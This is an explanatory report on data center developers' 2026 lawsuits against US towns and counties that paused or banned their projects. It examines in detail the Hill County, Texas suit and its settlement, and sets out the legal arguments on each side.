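# Data center developers' lawsuits against US local bans and moratoriums, 2026

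## How localities control data centers, and how the lawsuits began

In 2026, data center developers sued towns, cities and counties across the United States that had banned or paused their projects. Many of the projects were meant for artificial intelligence, which needs far more computing power, and therefore electricity, than earlier websites and office software. Residents objected to the demand on the grid and water supply, the noise and the loss of land, and local officials, including some who had at first welcomed the projects, stopped them. The developers argue, in various combinations, that the localities lacked the power to do so, skipped required steps or violated constitutional rights. Courts have ruled for both sides, and as of early December 2026 most of the suits are still open.

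### What a large data center is

A data center is a large facility that holds the equipment computers and networks need to run, chiefly servers and storage (Scott, *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, 2026). The industry measures these buildings in megawatts (MW) of electricity more than in floor space, because power limits how many chips a site can run. A "hyperscale" center, which has at least 5,000 servers, needs hundreds of megawatts, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026).

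A site in Trenton, Ohio, is a fairly typical example. The real estate company Prologis is developing it, reportedly for Amazon Web Services, with nearly a million square feet of floor space and a planned demand of 250 MW (Giella, 2026, *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*). An American home draws a little over one kilowatt on average, so at full load the site would need about as much power as 200,000 homes.

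The amount of land a data center occupies varies more. A project in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, would use about seven acres of industrial land, while a 300 MW proposal near Syracuse, New York, would use a 120-acre campus, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Updates on the Cloud*.

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many sites remove it by evaporating water. The Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a 100 MW center could use roughly 2 million liters (530,000 gallons) of water a day. That is as much water as about 1,800 homes use, at about 300 gallons a day each, while the center's electricity use equals that of about 80,000 homes. Water use depends heavily on the cooling design, but it can still be a lot for a small town's wells.

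The noise comes from cooling fans, which run day and night, and from on-site power sources. Both are common complaints, according to Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*. When DeKalb County, Georgia, imposed a 100-day pause on data centers in July 2025 over a campus proposed on about 95 acres, its commissioners cited noise, diesel exhaust from generators, water demand, stormwater and the risk of higher electric rates (Bommarito, *Moratorium Nation*, 2026).

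### Who builds one, who rents it, and what a year costs

The company that builds a data center is often not the company that uses it. The biggest users (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, often called hyperscalers) build some sites for themselves and rent space in others. A developer finds the land, arranges power and permits, raises the money and signs up a tenant, though the order varies.

Before a data center project becomes public, developers take purchase options on land and talk to utilities and economic development offices, typically under confidentiality agreements, according to *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The project usually becomes public only when it needs a government approval or a utility filing. By then the developer has spent money and may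 have had encouragement from officials, but the neighbors are hearing about the project for the first time. Several of the lawsuits stem from this delay in informing the public.

Most of the plaintiffs are developers of this kind. Some are large real estate firms, such as Prologis and Thor Equities. DC Blox specializes in data centers, and others appear to be companies formed for a single site. None of the plaintiffs in the timeline below is a hyperscaler, probably because a prospective tenant can rent elsewhere, while the developer still has the land.

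Delays are especially harmful to projects waiting for an electricity connection. A developer asks a utility or grid operator to connect a given load by a given date. Engineers study whether the lines and power plants can serve it and what upgrades it would require. The developer then puts down deposits and signs an agreement. Early requests generally get whatever spare capacity exists, and later ones wait for new equipment or help pay for it. To keep its place in the queue, a project commonly has to meet deadlines, such as one for showing that it controls its site. A one-year moratorium can therefore delay a project by more than a year, because a project that misses a deadline may have to reapply behind everyone who joined in the meantime.

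In New York, nearly 12,000 MW of data center requests were waiting in the queue in May 2026, and more than 8,000 MW of that had arrived in 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center moratorium*. In Texas, a pause in Hill County threatened one project's chance to qualify for "Batch Zero", the first group of large customers that the state's grid operator planned to study together. The rules are also changing while projects wait. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large loads.

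It is hard to say how much a local pause adds to the delays a project would have had anyway. Goldman Sachs forecasts that roughly half of the AI capacity scheduled through 2028 will be late, and JPMorgan says builders have yet to start work on 60% of what they planned for 2027. The Next Web's *Data-centre bans top 500 as New York and Texas join the pushback* reports both estimates and attributes the delays to shortages of transformers, chips, materials and labor. A developer that says it lost a tenant because of a moratorium might have missed its deadline anyway, and a court would have to resolve that question before awarding damages.

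### Zoning, moratoriums and bans

American localities control building mostly through zoning, which divides land into districts and sets the uses allowed in each. When the code allows a use by right, no discretionary vote is needed, and staff approve any plans that meet written standards. For a special use permit, a council or board holds a hearing and then decides whether to allow that one project, often with conditions. Many codes also prohibit any use they do not list.

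The written standards may limit noise or height, and they often include setbacks, which are minimum distances from property lines, streets or sensitive areas. The AI Now Institute's *Zoning & Land Use*, advocacy guidance for communities facing these projects, recommends that cities set them specifically for data centers. A developer can usually design around a setback if the parcel is big enough, so the rule may shrink or move a project without stopping it.

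Many older zoning codes do not mention data centers, so officials must decide whether a 250 MW campus counts as a warehouse, an office or light industry. Bommarito links the surge in moratoriums in early 2026 to proposals arriving in places that had no zoning rules for data centers. Other places had written rules and later regretted them. Trenton amended its code in 2025 to allow data centers in an industrial district, a year before its voters turned against large ones. A locality can tighten its rules by requiring a special use permit where it once allowed data centers by right, or by removing them from the list of allowed uses. In *No Buildout For Billionaires* (2026), the campaign network Local Progress urges local officials to replace "rubber-stamp approvals" with stricter review, on the theory that companies are counting on quick, easy permits.

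A moratorium is a temporary stop on accepting, approving or building a kind of project, usually while officials write new rules. A ban has no end date and forbids such projects in all or part of the locality. According to Bommarito, most moratoriums last six to 12 months, but Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150 days, Manitowoc County, Wisconsin, chose 18 months, and Harvey County, Kansas, chose a pause that lasts through 2028.

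The moratorium in Montgomery County, Maryland, has most of the usual features. It stops permits for large data centers for 18 months while the state and county study their effects. S&P Global (2026) reports that the county defines "large" as a facility, or a group of facilities, with a combined monthly demand of at least 25 MW. This excludes ordinary server rooms and prevents developers from avoiding the limit by splitting a campus into several buildings. The pause covers projects that have not yet received building permits, a cutoff that causes many of the disputes. It may block a developer that already has land, plans and a pending application, whereas Charlotte's council exempted existing projects.

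Moratoriums and bans are less distinct in practice than in their definitions. A council can extend a moratorium, and a later council can repeal a ban. A moratorium can also lead to a ban. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, a sequence that the AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* cites as a strong example. A 12-month pause may be as final as a ban for a developer with a power deadline next spring, but the two are different to a judge, because a pause with a study attached comes with a justification and an end date.

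Towns and counties have no inherent power to restrict data centers. States hold the police power, the general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare, and a locality has only as much of it as its state grants. Many states grant their cities home rule, which lets a city act unless state law forbids it. Counties more often get a list of specific powers, and in Texas most counties cannot zone at all. An act outside a local body's powers is ultra vires and therefore void, so the same one-year moratorium can be lawful inside a city limit and unlawful just outside it. States can also take these powers back, but Tyndall and colleagues found little sign of that for data centers by July 2026, with West Virginia's state-led permitting as perhaps the only exception. The Trump administration's 2025 order to speed up data center permits instructs federal agencies and does not change local zoning.

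### How many places have acted

Restrictions spread very quickly in the summer of 2026, but published counts of them differ by a factor of ten.

Localities adopted 80 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025, according to figures from Bommarito's tracker that Arnold & Porter reported in mid-August. The tracker counts legal instruments, such as ordinances and resolutions, which Bommarito collected with AI research agents from about 4,400 documents. Its April edition held 222 instruments in 30 states, 148 of them in force. The rest were proposals or had expired, been replaced or been rescinded. The tracker also covers solar, wind, battery storage and cryptocurrency mining, so its overall total is not limited to data centers, but Arnold & Porter describe the June and 2025 figures as data center moratoriums.

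On July 29, the Bipartisan Policy Center reported a much lower figure of 54 local moratoriums enacted nationwide. This must be an undercount, because Bommarito had already found data center pauses in 34 Michigan communities and at least 24 Georgia jurisdictions by April, at least 58 in total. Tyndall and colleagues link to a list kept by Good Jobs First, which monitors corporate subsidies. The figure of 54 probably comes from such a list rather than a search of local records.

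Heatmap News, which covers energy and climate, published the broadest of the three counts on July 30. It found more than 530 local laws in 42 states, nearly 190 of them since June 1. The count includes laws that restrict data centers as well as those that stop them, and The Next Web cautions that many of the local measures are setback, noise or water rules. The total is useful for showing how many local governments are worried, but it overstates the number of places where nobody can build.

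Other counts fall in between or above, for similar reasons. Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoriums since 2023, the vast majority from 2026. The National League of Cities, which represents municipal governments, found at least 76 localities that had attempted a moratorium or ban, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). That total includes failed attempts and is clearly incomplete. The league listed three permanent bans nationwide in August, when Hayes (2026), in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers*, counted more than 25 in New Jersey. The latest figure is 632 jurisdictions, published on September 10 by GatherGov, a company that monitors the meetings of more than 9,000 local governments. Adhikari (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker*,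 drew it from meeting records, which cover small towns that a search of news stories would miss.

By late summer, hundreds of places had some restriction on data centers. Most of the restrictions were new, and most were temporary. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, describes the local moratoriums as mostly pauses for writing development standards, and Tyndall and colleagues say the same of almost every one they reviewed. New Jersey, where towns went straight to bans, looks like an exception.

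### The lawsuits

Developers filed several suits between January and July 2026, before many people were discussing them as a pattern. In April, attorneys at the law firm Vorys wrote in a client alert that many moratoriums were open to challenge. The same attorneys now represent Thor Equities against the city of Urbana, Ohio. By mid-June, developers were threatening rural North Texas counties with legal action, as Arauz Peña (2026) reported in *Rural North Texas counties trying to regulate data centers face legal threats*.

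The press began describing the lawsuits as a wave on July 29, with Miller's (2026) *Amid US community pushback on data centers, developers fight back in court*. Bloomberg Law reported on the suits in August, and Tom's Hardware brought its account to a wider audience on August 12 in *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*. On August 21, Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) called the federal suits a new front but noted that the latest ones were far from the first of their kind.

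Some filing dates are missing. In the timeline below, "by" marks the date of a published report that mentions the suit, which the developer may have filed weeks or months earlier.

- January 2026, judging by the low docket number: Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing sues the city of Imperial, California, and alleges retaliation by officials.
- Late May: RCM Hill sues Hill County, Texas, which rescinds its moratorium about a week later.
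- July: National Land Developers sues Andover Township, New Jersey, over its ban.
- By August 5: Monroe Township, New Jersey, faces a suit as well.
- Early August: DC Blox sues Nashville, Tennessee, over a zoning moratorium.
- Early August: Wixom Industrial One sues Wixom, Michigan, over a moratorium adopted under the police power.
- By August 12: a cryptocurrency mining company sues Hawkins County, Tennessee.
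- By August 14: ECO TIP West sues Chatham County, North Carolina, over its moratorium.
- By August 14: Thor Equities sues Urbana, Ohio.
- November 12: Prologis sues Trenton, Ohio, nine days after voters there banned data centers above 25 MW.

The list is surely incomplete. Heatmap News could not establish how many such cases exist, because federal court filings are hard to search and state court cases are even harder to find. Even if the true number is several times larger, only a small share of the localities with restrictions have been sued. In New Jersey, two of the more than 25 localities with restrictions had faced a suit by early August. Opponents of data centers bring more of the local challenges than developers do, contesting rezonings and approvals, so councils can also be sued for approving a project.

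As of August 14, no court had ruled on the merits of any developer's challenge to a moratorium in Arnold & Porter's survey, though some challenges had led localities to settle or to rescind their moratoriums. A developer may therefore get what it wants without winning in court. Daniel Metzger, who directs the Cities Climate Law Initiative at Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, told Heatmap News that such a suit costs a developer relatively little but imposes a real cost on the local government defending it. Metzger expects many more suits if the early ones succeed.

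## The developers' case, and the suit against Hill County, Texas

Most of the developers say that a local government allowed or even invited a data center, that a company spent money because of that, and that the government then changed the rules. Miller reported that by July 2026 developers were arguing in court that localities cannot back out of billion-dollar projects they have encouraged or approved.

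Prologis has one of the developers' stronger cases. The company says Trenton, Ohio, approved its construction plans after changing the zoning code to allow data centers. According to Giella, Prologis calls the project "vested, permitted and substantially constructed" and argues that the voters' ban cannot lawfully apply to it.

ECO TIP West makes a similar argument against Chatham County, North Carolina. Its site has been zoned for heavy industry since 2018, and state and local officials promoted the area to manufacturers and technology companies. In late October 2025 the county issued a zoning permit confirming that a data center was allowed there by right once public water and sewer service became available. The company says the utilities were in place and that it has spent more than $11 million, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium*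 (2026). The county adopted its moratorium after local opposition.

Developers also object that public anger caused these reversals. Andover Township, New Jersey, is probably their best example. Its officials moved to rezone an industrial site for a data center, then banned data centers within months, after videos of residents berating the township committee went viral. "All the money in the world isn't worth the divisiveness," Mayor Tom Walsh told Hayes. A developer can quote that as evidence that the township was reacting to a crowd and not to noise or water use, although Walsh could answer that listening to residents is a mayor's job. The law firm Vorys went further in its client alert, attributing the restrictions to constituents' "speculation" about grid capacity, water use and environmental impacts. That is a little unfair, since the figures for power demand usually come from the developers.

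Developers also argue in several federal suits that moratoriums single out one lawful industry, according to Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*. In its *Plaintiff’s Original Complaint* (2026), RCM Hill argues that Hill County, Texas, put the whole burden of its pause on data centers and left other industrial development alone. This is only partly right, because the pause also covered power generation and large battery storage projects, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*.

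Developers and their lawyers also argue that the country needs the capacity. John Crossley, a lawyer at K&L Gates, told Bloomberg Law that if communities refuse all data centers, especially in places that need them and have room, "that's going to be a problem." *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), by the law firm McGuireWoods, puts the value of projects that local restrictions have blocked or delayed at $64 billion. A delayed project may still open and a blocked one may move to another county, so the figure does not show how much capacity the country has lost. The need for capacity is more a policy argument than a legal one, and none of RCM Hill's claims depends on it.

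All three law firms serve developers and investors, or hope to. Vorys represents Thor Equities, and K&L Gates ended its note on the Hill County case by offering its services. Such notes are partly advertising, and the firms benefit if a moratorium looks threatening but beatable. The notes are a good guide to the claims developers will bring, but a poor guide to whether those claims will succeed.

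### RCM Hill's project and the county judge's letter

The Hill County case is worth studying closely because it is over and the complaint gives the developer's costs and deadlines in unusual detail.

Hill County is a rural county about 55 miles south of Fort Worth. Its governing body, the commissioners court, is a board, not a court of law. Its members are four commissioners and the county judge, who presides. Shane Brassell was county judge in 2026.

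RCM Hill finds and prepares land for data centers. It approached a transmission company about power in January 2025. Between April 2025 and January 2026, it signed contracts with four landowners for the right to buy more than 800 adjoining acres, outside any city, for more than $80 million. That price made sense only if the land could be used for a data center. The company planned a 1,235 MW data center called Project Aquila, about five times the size of the Trenton project.

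RCM Hill said it had spent more than 16 months and nearly $1 million on the project by the time it sued, though elsewhere in the complaint the figure is "more than $800,000". The money went to deposits, surveys and studies, including $183,000 for a study of the grid connection and $100,000 to a local electric cooperative. The total was roughly 1% of the price of the land, which the company did not yet own.

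RCM Hill had a letter from Hill County rather than a permit like ECO TIP's, because the county had no such permit to give. Brassell signed a statement on county letterhead that the county had no zoning plan and did not require a building permit, though it required one for septic systems. The company called this confirmation critical to its choice of the site.

The letter is weak as a promise because it describes the county's rules at the time and does not commit the county to keeping them. RCM Hill's reliance was more reasonable if Texas counties have no power to adopt such rules, since a developer need not plan for a rule that the county cannot make. RCM Hill's complaint about broken expectations therefore depends heavily on its argument about county powers.

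### The vote of May 12

Much of the local anger was about another developer's project. The Texas Tribune reported that residents and officials were worried about a 300-acre development that Provident Data Centers had proposed in north Hillsboro. Brassell knew of at least eight projects in the county, but only through word of mouth about farmers who had sold land. Developers' representatives asked the commissioners to reject the moratorium and said their projects would bring money for schools and roads. Some had called Commissioner Jim Holcomb as late as 10 p.m. the night before.

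The officials openly doubted that the moratorium was legal. According to RCM Hill, which quotes a recording of the meeting, Brassell said of the measure, "it's illegal." When Commissioner Scotty Hawkins said he wanted to do it the right way, Holcomb replied that there was no right way, "cause it's against the law." One member asked whether a revision would make the moratorium legal. The county attorney, David Holmes, answered that they could revise it however they wanted, but he did not believe they had the authority to enact it.

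The moratorium passed 3-2 anyway, with Brassell, Holcomb and Larry Crumpton in favor and Hawkins and Martin Lake against. It stopped new construction in the unincorporated parts of the county for one year, and it appears to have been the first data center moratorium by a Texas county.

RCM Hill used these quotations to argue that the three officials had knowingly broken the law, which is more serious than misreading it. But Holcomb told The Texas Tribune he hoped state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" in getting some regulations, not as defiance. Brassell and at least two commissioners expected developers to sue.

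### Why a one-year pause threatened the project

On the day of the vote, RCM Hill learned from its transmission company that ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, had approved the two technical studies required to enter Batch Zero.

ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas. Utilities used to study each large new customer separately and send the results to ERCOT for approval, which led to repeated restudies and a growing backlog, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). By August, requests to connect totaled about 474,000 MW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to the law firm Pillsbury. ERCOT will use Batch Zero, the one-time transition to joint studies, to divide the available transmission capacity among the projects.

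A project that is already running or well advanced enters Batch Zero as "base load", and ERCOT treats its demand as settled. A less advanced project can enter as "studied load" and receive a share of the capacity after the study, possibly less than it asked for. All other projects wait for a later batch. RCM Hill put the delay at "a year or more" in one part of its complaint and roughly two years in another.

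Under the rules, a developer must attest in a sworn statement that it holds every discretionary approval the local government requires, such as a rezoning or a special use permit. If it needs none, it must attest to that and explain why. Before May 12, RCM Hill could easily do this by pointing to Brassell's letter. But the moratorium barred construction and let the commissioners grant waivers. A waiver is a discretionary approval, and RCM Hill did not have one, so it could no longer swear that it had every approval it needed or that it needed none.

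The halt to construction may have been a smaller problem. Under the planning rules published by ERCOT (2026), a studied load must plan to start drawing power no earlier than January 1, 2028. That is more than seven months after the moratorium would have ended. The power deadlines were much closer:

- **July 10, 2026:** The developer has to meet the conditions for base load and give its attestations to its utility.
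- **July 24:** The utility has to pass the information to ERCOT, and the developer has to have posted financial security. RCM Hill expected to owe $50,000 per MW, which for 1,235 MW comes to $61.75 million.
- **August 7:** ERCOT has to tell the utilities how it has classified each project.

RCM Hill therefore had 73 days after the vote to raise more than 60 times what it had spent so far. The deposit was partly refundable, and the company said investors and lenders had been keen to fund it until they heard about the moratorium. It said talks with possible tenants also stopped. These are a plaintiff's allegations, but they are believable, because a lender has little reason to put up $61.75 million for a site where the county has just forbidden construction.

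The argument about the attestation is weaker. RCM Hill said it had qualified as a studied load, but the approvals condition is on the list for base load. Under the final rules, which Texas regulators approved on June 18, a studied load needs approved studies, rights to the land, the deposit and a set of disclosures, with no separate item for local approvals. A project with valid studies can qualify as a studied load even if it fails another of the base-load tests.

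RCM Hill told the court that its removal from Batch Zero was "almost certain" without the attestation, but the final rules do not support that claim. The company had some basis for its fear, because it was working from a draft dated May 15 and a moratorium might also have complicated the disclosures. The attestation would have mattered most if RCM Hill had sought base load, which also required more advanced preparations, such as a binding contract with a general contractor.

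The deadlines later proved less strict than they had appeared in May. On July 23 ERCOT offered to consider exceptions for developers that substantially met a condition but missed one element of it (*Batch Zero Eligibility Submissions and Good Cause Exception Process for PGRR145*, 2026). On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data center projects seeking a connection, and ERCOT announced the same day that it would not issue the August 7 classifications. Regulators approved the schedule change on August 20. ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Project Aquila would therefore have had to wait for its classification even without a county moratorium, though RCM Hill could not have known this when it sued.

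### What the company asked for

The day after the vote, RCM Hill demanded in writing that the county rescind the moratorium by May 20. The county did not, and on May 27 the company sued it in federal court, together with the three officials who had voted yes. The complaint has seven counts:

- **Count I, against all defendants:** The moratorium is ultra vires and void.
- **Count II, against the three officials:** Their votes were ultra vires, and the court should forbid them to enforce the measure.
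- **Count III, against the county:** The moratorium is a regulatory taking under the US Constitution, a rule so burdensome that the government must pay for it.
- **Count IV, against all defendants:** They violated procedural due process, the right to notice and a hearing, and substantive due process, the protection against arbitrary government action.
- **Count V, against the county:** The moratorium is also a taking under the Texas Constitution.
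- **Count VI, against all defendants:** They violated the Texas guarantee of "due course of law", the state's counterpart to due process.
- **Count VII, against the county:** The moratorium breaks the state's ban on retroactive laws and on laws that impair contracts.

Counts III and IV rely on Section 1983, the federal statute that lets people sue local governments and officials for violating federal rights. RCM Hill used its allegation that it was singled out to support the takings and due process claims. It did not bring an equal protection count, which would have accused the county of treating similar businesses differently without an adequate reason.

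The company warned that the county could owe it more than $100 million, and most press coverage led with that figure. Its more urgent request was for a preliminary injunction, a court order suspending the moratorium while the case went on. The requested order would also have barred the county from telling ERCOT, the utilities, investors or lenders that the moratorium was valid, and from citing it as a reason not to confirm that the site needed no permits. With such an order, RCM Hill could have made its attestation and gone back to its lenders before July.

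### Repeal and settlement

On June 4, before any judge had ruled, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium. The vote came eight days after the suit. Goldenstein wrote in The Texas Tribune that it came two weeks after the moratorium's adoption, but the dates are 23 days apart. Holcomb cited the county's "exposure" to liability. Crumpton also gave liability as his reason and said, "We tried," according to The Lakelander's *County rescinds data center moratorium* (2026).

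At the same meeting, the commissioners adopted a development checklist that local opponents of the projects had proposed. It applies to data centers, power plants, battery storage and other large developments. Before a developer asks the county for a road agreement, a tax abatement, a subdivision approval or any other discretionary action, it must submit a package covering water use, noise, drainage, emissions, emergency planning and other matters. It must also put money in escrow so the county can hire outside engineers to review the plans.

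The checklist seems to get its force from things developers want from the county. Brassell said it rested on several state statutes, but whether it is lawful is less clear. K&L Gates questioned the county's authority to adopt the new process in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026), and warned clients that such reviews can slow or deter projects without formally blocking them.

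The suit continued after the repeal. Holmes said on June 9 that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal but that RCM Hill had given no sign of dropping the case, according to The Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026). The company had argued before the repeal that such a step would not cancel its claim to compensation for the time the moratorium was in force. By mid-July it had withdrawn the suit. The local television station KXXV reported that the county agreed to pay $100,000 from a contingency fund toward the company's legal fees, and that the company was still proposing its campus near Hillsboro.

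The settlement did not resolve whether Texas counties can adopt moratoriums. In May, Robert Paterson, a land use professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had told The Texas Tribune that the state had no "good test case" on the question, and it still lacked one after Hill County settled. The repeal is weaker evidence than K&L Gates suggested when it wrote that the move "appears to validate" the claim that Texas counties lack broad authority to halt projects. Holcomb had called the measure unlawful in May but voted for it anyway, so his view of the law probably had not changed by the time of the repeal. By then, however, a company had sued the county and named a nine-figure sum.

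The payment is also not evidence that RCM Hill had lost anything like $100 million, since the county paid a thousandth of that, and only for legal fees. The repeal came 36 days before the first ERCOT deadline, which would have made large damages hard to prove. It also gave the company most of what it needed. The company had a deposit due in July, so a quick repeal was probably worth more to it than a favorable judgment two years later. Other developers can reasonably conclude that suing a small county may work quickly, at least when its officials have been recorded saying that they are breaking the law.

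Brassell considered the moratorium a success even after voting to end it. He told Goldenstein that some "less desirable" projects had left the county, and that the pause had given the county time to write the checklist and learn about projects nobody had told it about. After the settlement, he told KXXV that the lawsuit "still feels like a loss in many ways" but had brought state and national attention. His point about hidden projects is credible, because some developers contacted the county only after it proposed the moratorium. But starting with the checklist might have brought out the same information with less trouble.

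## The local governments' case

Hill County gave up before a judge heard its side. Most of the other local governments have more arguments available, partly because they have the power to zone. They say their codes predate data centers of this size, and that without a pause a developer can secure the right to build under the old rules while officials are still writing new ones. They also say a council is allowed to change its mind, especially when a project's neighbors bear most of its harms.

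### Old codes and the race to file

Most local governments have classed data centers as industrial. According to Smart Growth America's *Data centers are here and more are coming*, this makes sense on paper because the buildings look like warehouses and get few visitors, but the resemblance largely ends there. Bommarito's *Moratorium Nation* puts a hyperscale center's electricity use at 200 to 400 watts per square foot, up to 50 times that of a typical commercial building. It also reports round-the-clock outdoor noise of 75 to 85 decibels and only 50 to 150 permanent workers. A code written for warehouses may limit height and truck traffic, but it probably doesn't address constant noise.

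Bommarito found that officials cite this gap more often than any other reason for a moratorium. But only about 40% of the moratorium ordinances document such a gap, while about 64% state an intention to study the subject.

The argument for a moratorium is that it stops developers from applying under the old rules while a local government writes new ones. New rules take months of studies and hearings, and a developer who expects them has a strong reason to apply first. This happened in Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, which adopted data center zoning in October 2026. Giella reported that on November 12 the city's planning commission approved a data center 5-0 under the old rules because the developers had applied before the change. The developers said they would try to meet as many of the new requirements as possible, but they do not have to. Pennsylvania is one of two states where localities cannot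 adopt moratoriums, so Bethlehem could not hold the application back while it wrote the ordinance.

In 2002, the US Supreme Court accepted the timing argument in a case about a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe. It called moratoriums "an essential tool of successful development" and reasoned that without them, landowners would rush to build before a plan was ready.

A local government that defends a pause this way has to produce some rules. Mason, Michigan, lifted its 90-day moratorium in under five weeks, after creating a new zoning district for technology projects, but DeKalb County, Georgia, has extended its original 100-day pause several times. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a client alert for developers and investors, says that many localities end their pauses once permanent standards are in place, and that the standards may matter more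 to a project than the pause did. For a developer with a close power deadline, the pause would matter more.

### Changing course after residents object

Mayor Tom Walsh does not seem embarrassed by Andover Township's reversal, though it looks bad in a developer's complaint. He told Hayes he had been "naive" about how residents would react, and said of the lawsuit, "We feel very good about our position." Zoning is legislation, and councils often amend legislation. In Virginia, the Prince William County board voted unanimously on September 22 to end automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis and Yurrita, 2026, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*). The county had earlier approved one of the largest data center complexes ever proposed.

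Courts usually defer to local governments on zoning. Since 1926, when the Supreme Court upheld the zoning code of Euclid, Ohio, judges have let a zoning choice stand if its merits are "fairly debatable".

Developers reply that objection by residents is not a legal ground for stopping a project. The company suing over Imperial County's moratorium says California allows an emergency pause only for a "current and immediate threat" to health, safety or welfare, and that community opposition is not evidence of one. Thor Equities argues that Urbana, Ohio, had no new reason to oppose its project. According to Peak of Ohio's *Thor Equities files federal lawsuit against Urbana over data center project*, the company says the city annexed and rezoned the land and amended its code in April 2025 to permit data centers. The company says it then invested more than $19.6 million, but the city denied its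 application and adopted a moratorium after the public turned against the project.

The localities argue that residents object to noise, water use and pollution, and that the police power exists to address such problems. Bommarito found that the complaints at public hearings match the reasons written into the moratoriums. This helps the localities show that they had a proper subject for regulation, but Bommarito notes that it also suggests officials are responding to constituents rather than acting on their own initiative.

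The localities generally have the stronger argument here, since a law does not become invalid because voters wanted it. But a council is in a weak position if it can cite only public anger, and it helps to have a reason that does not depend on that anger. Eagan, Minnesota, has one in its dispute with Eagan Capital. The city says it refused the company a permit because staff had found trailer-mounted chillers running without the required permits, and because the zoning did not allow the proposed use. It told MPR News' *Data centers in Minnesota* (2026) that it "intends to vigorously defend its moratorium through the legal process."

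It is also hard for a developer to claim that a locality singled it out if the locality adopted its restrictions before anyone had proposed a project. Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, reported that some governments now adopt restrictions this early.

### The harms, and how good the evidence is

Noise is the most local harm. Neighbors of data centers have reported headaches, nausea, vertigo and lost sleep, according to EESI, an environmental policy institute in Washington. Much of the sound is low-frequency, which ordinary decibel meters measure poorly, so a town may be unable to enforce its noise ordinance.

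Measurements do not always support the noise complaints. In May 2025, consultants from Nelson Acoustical (2025) monitored the Great Oaks area for Prince William County and could not distinguish the data center's noise from traffic noise by ear or with a single measurement. The low-frequency noise they attributed to the center stayed within the limits they used. Higher-pitched noise exceeded the limit at night but appeared to come from cars and trucks.

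The health evidence is disputed. A researcher told WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, in August 2026 that communities near data centers were clearly suffering health effects. *Noise & Infrasound*, a page for residents from the government of Linn Valley, Kansas, is more cautious. It cites a systematic review that found some links between low-frequency noise and annoyance, poor sleep and headaches, but rated the evidence as limited, particularly for chronic illness. The page also says it is inaccurate to present illness from data center infrasound (sound too low-pitched to hear) as an established fact. Local governments do not need to prove illness to limit noise, because annoyance and poor sleep are sufficient grounds.

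Estimates of water use vary by a factor of almost ten. Local Progress tells officials that a single data center can use 5 million gallons a day, as much as a city of 50,000 people. *Community Protection for Data Center Siting and Permitting*, by Plunkett Cooney, a law firm that represents municipalities, gives 530,000 gallons a day for a 100 MW center, the same figure as the International Energy Agency. Both estimates can be right, because a center using water at the lower rate would reach 5 million gallons a day at about 940 MW. But few projects are that big, so the larger figure is a poor guide to a typical one. A town worried about its wells could also let a project go ahead but require a closed-loop system, which recirculates its water.

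Power bills are a real concern but a weak reason for a local pause. Local Progress, a campaign group, says customers in seven of the 13 states served by PJM, the country's largest grid operator, paid $4.4 billion in 2024 for transmission for data centers, and that rates across all 13 could rise 30% to 60% by 2030. It is hard to know how much of that increase would happen without data centers. *Moratorium Nation* reports that the utility Dominion Energy asked for an increase of about 15% in Virginia and attributed only part of it to data centers.

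Even if the figures are right, utilities spread these costs over a whole region. A data center in the next county may raise a household's bill as much as one nearby, so a town that bans data centers gets little relief unless its neighbors do the same. State regulators are better placed to act. In Michigan, they have approved terms under which customers above 100 MW sign 15-year contracts with Consumers Energy, pay for most of the power they reserve even if they do not use it, and owe a fee if they leave early.

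People in local debates often confuse two kinds of on-site generators. Most data centers have backup generators, often diesel, which run mainly during tests and outages. A few sites use gas turbines as a main source of power. WPLN's August report covered noise from the turbines at Elon Musk's xAI site in Southaven, Mississippi, where low-frequency sound can pass over the barriers that owners put up. Southaven is good evidence about living next to a small power plant, but much weaker evidence about living near a center that gets its electricity from the grid, where exhaust and noise depend on how many hours a year the backup engines run.

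The localities are right that a few neighbors bear the noise and exhaust while people everywhere use the computing. But some of the benefits are local too. Thor estimates that its project would add $3 million a year to Urbana's budget, and a town that refuses a data center gives up such revenue.

### Who advises the localities

The law firm Plunkett Cooney has a practice group that helps municipalities write data center moratoriums and defends them in court. Its page about this work is an advertisement, as are the notes from developers' law firms. Public-interest lawyers also help municipalities. In Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*, Daniel Metzger advises them to keep a pause short, apply it only to future projects, exempt pending applications and allow hardship exceptions. Each of these steps makes a court less likely to order compensation.

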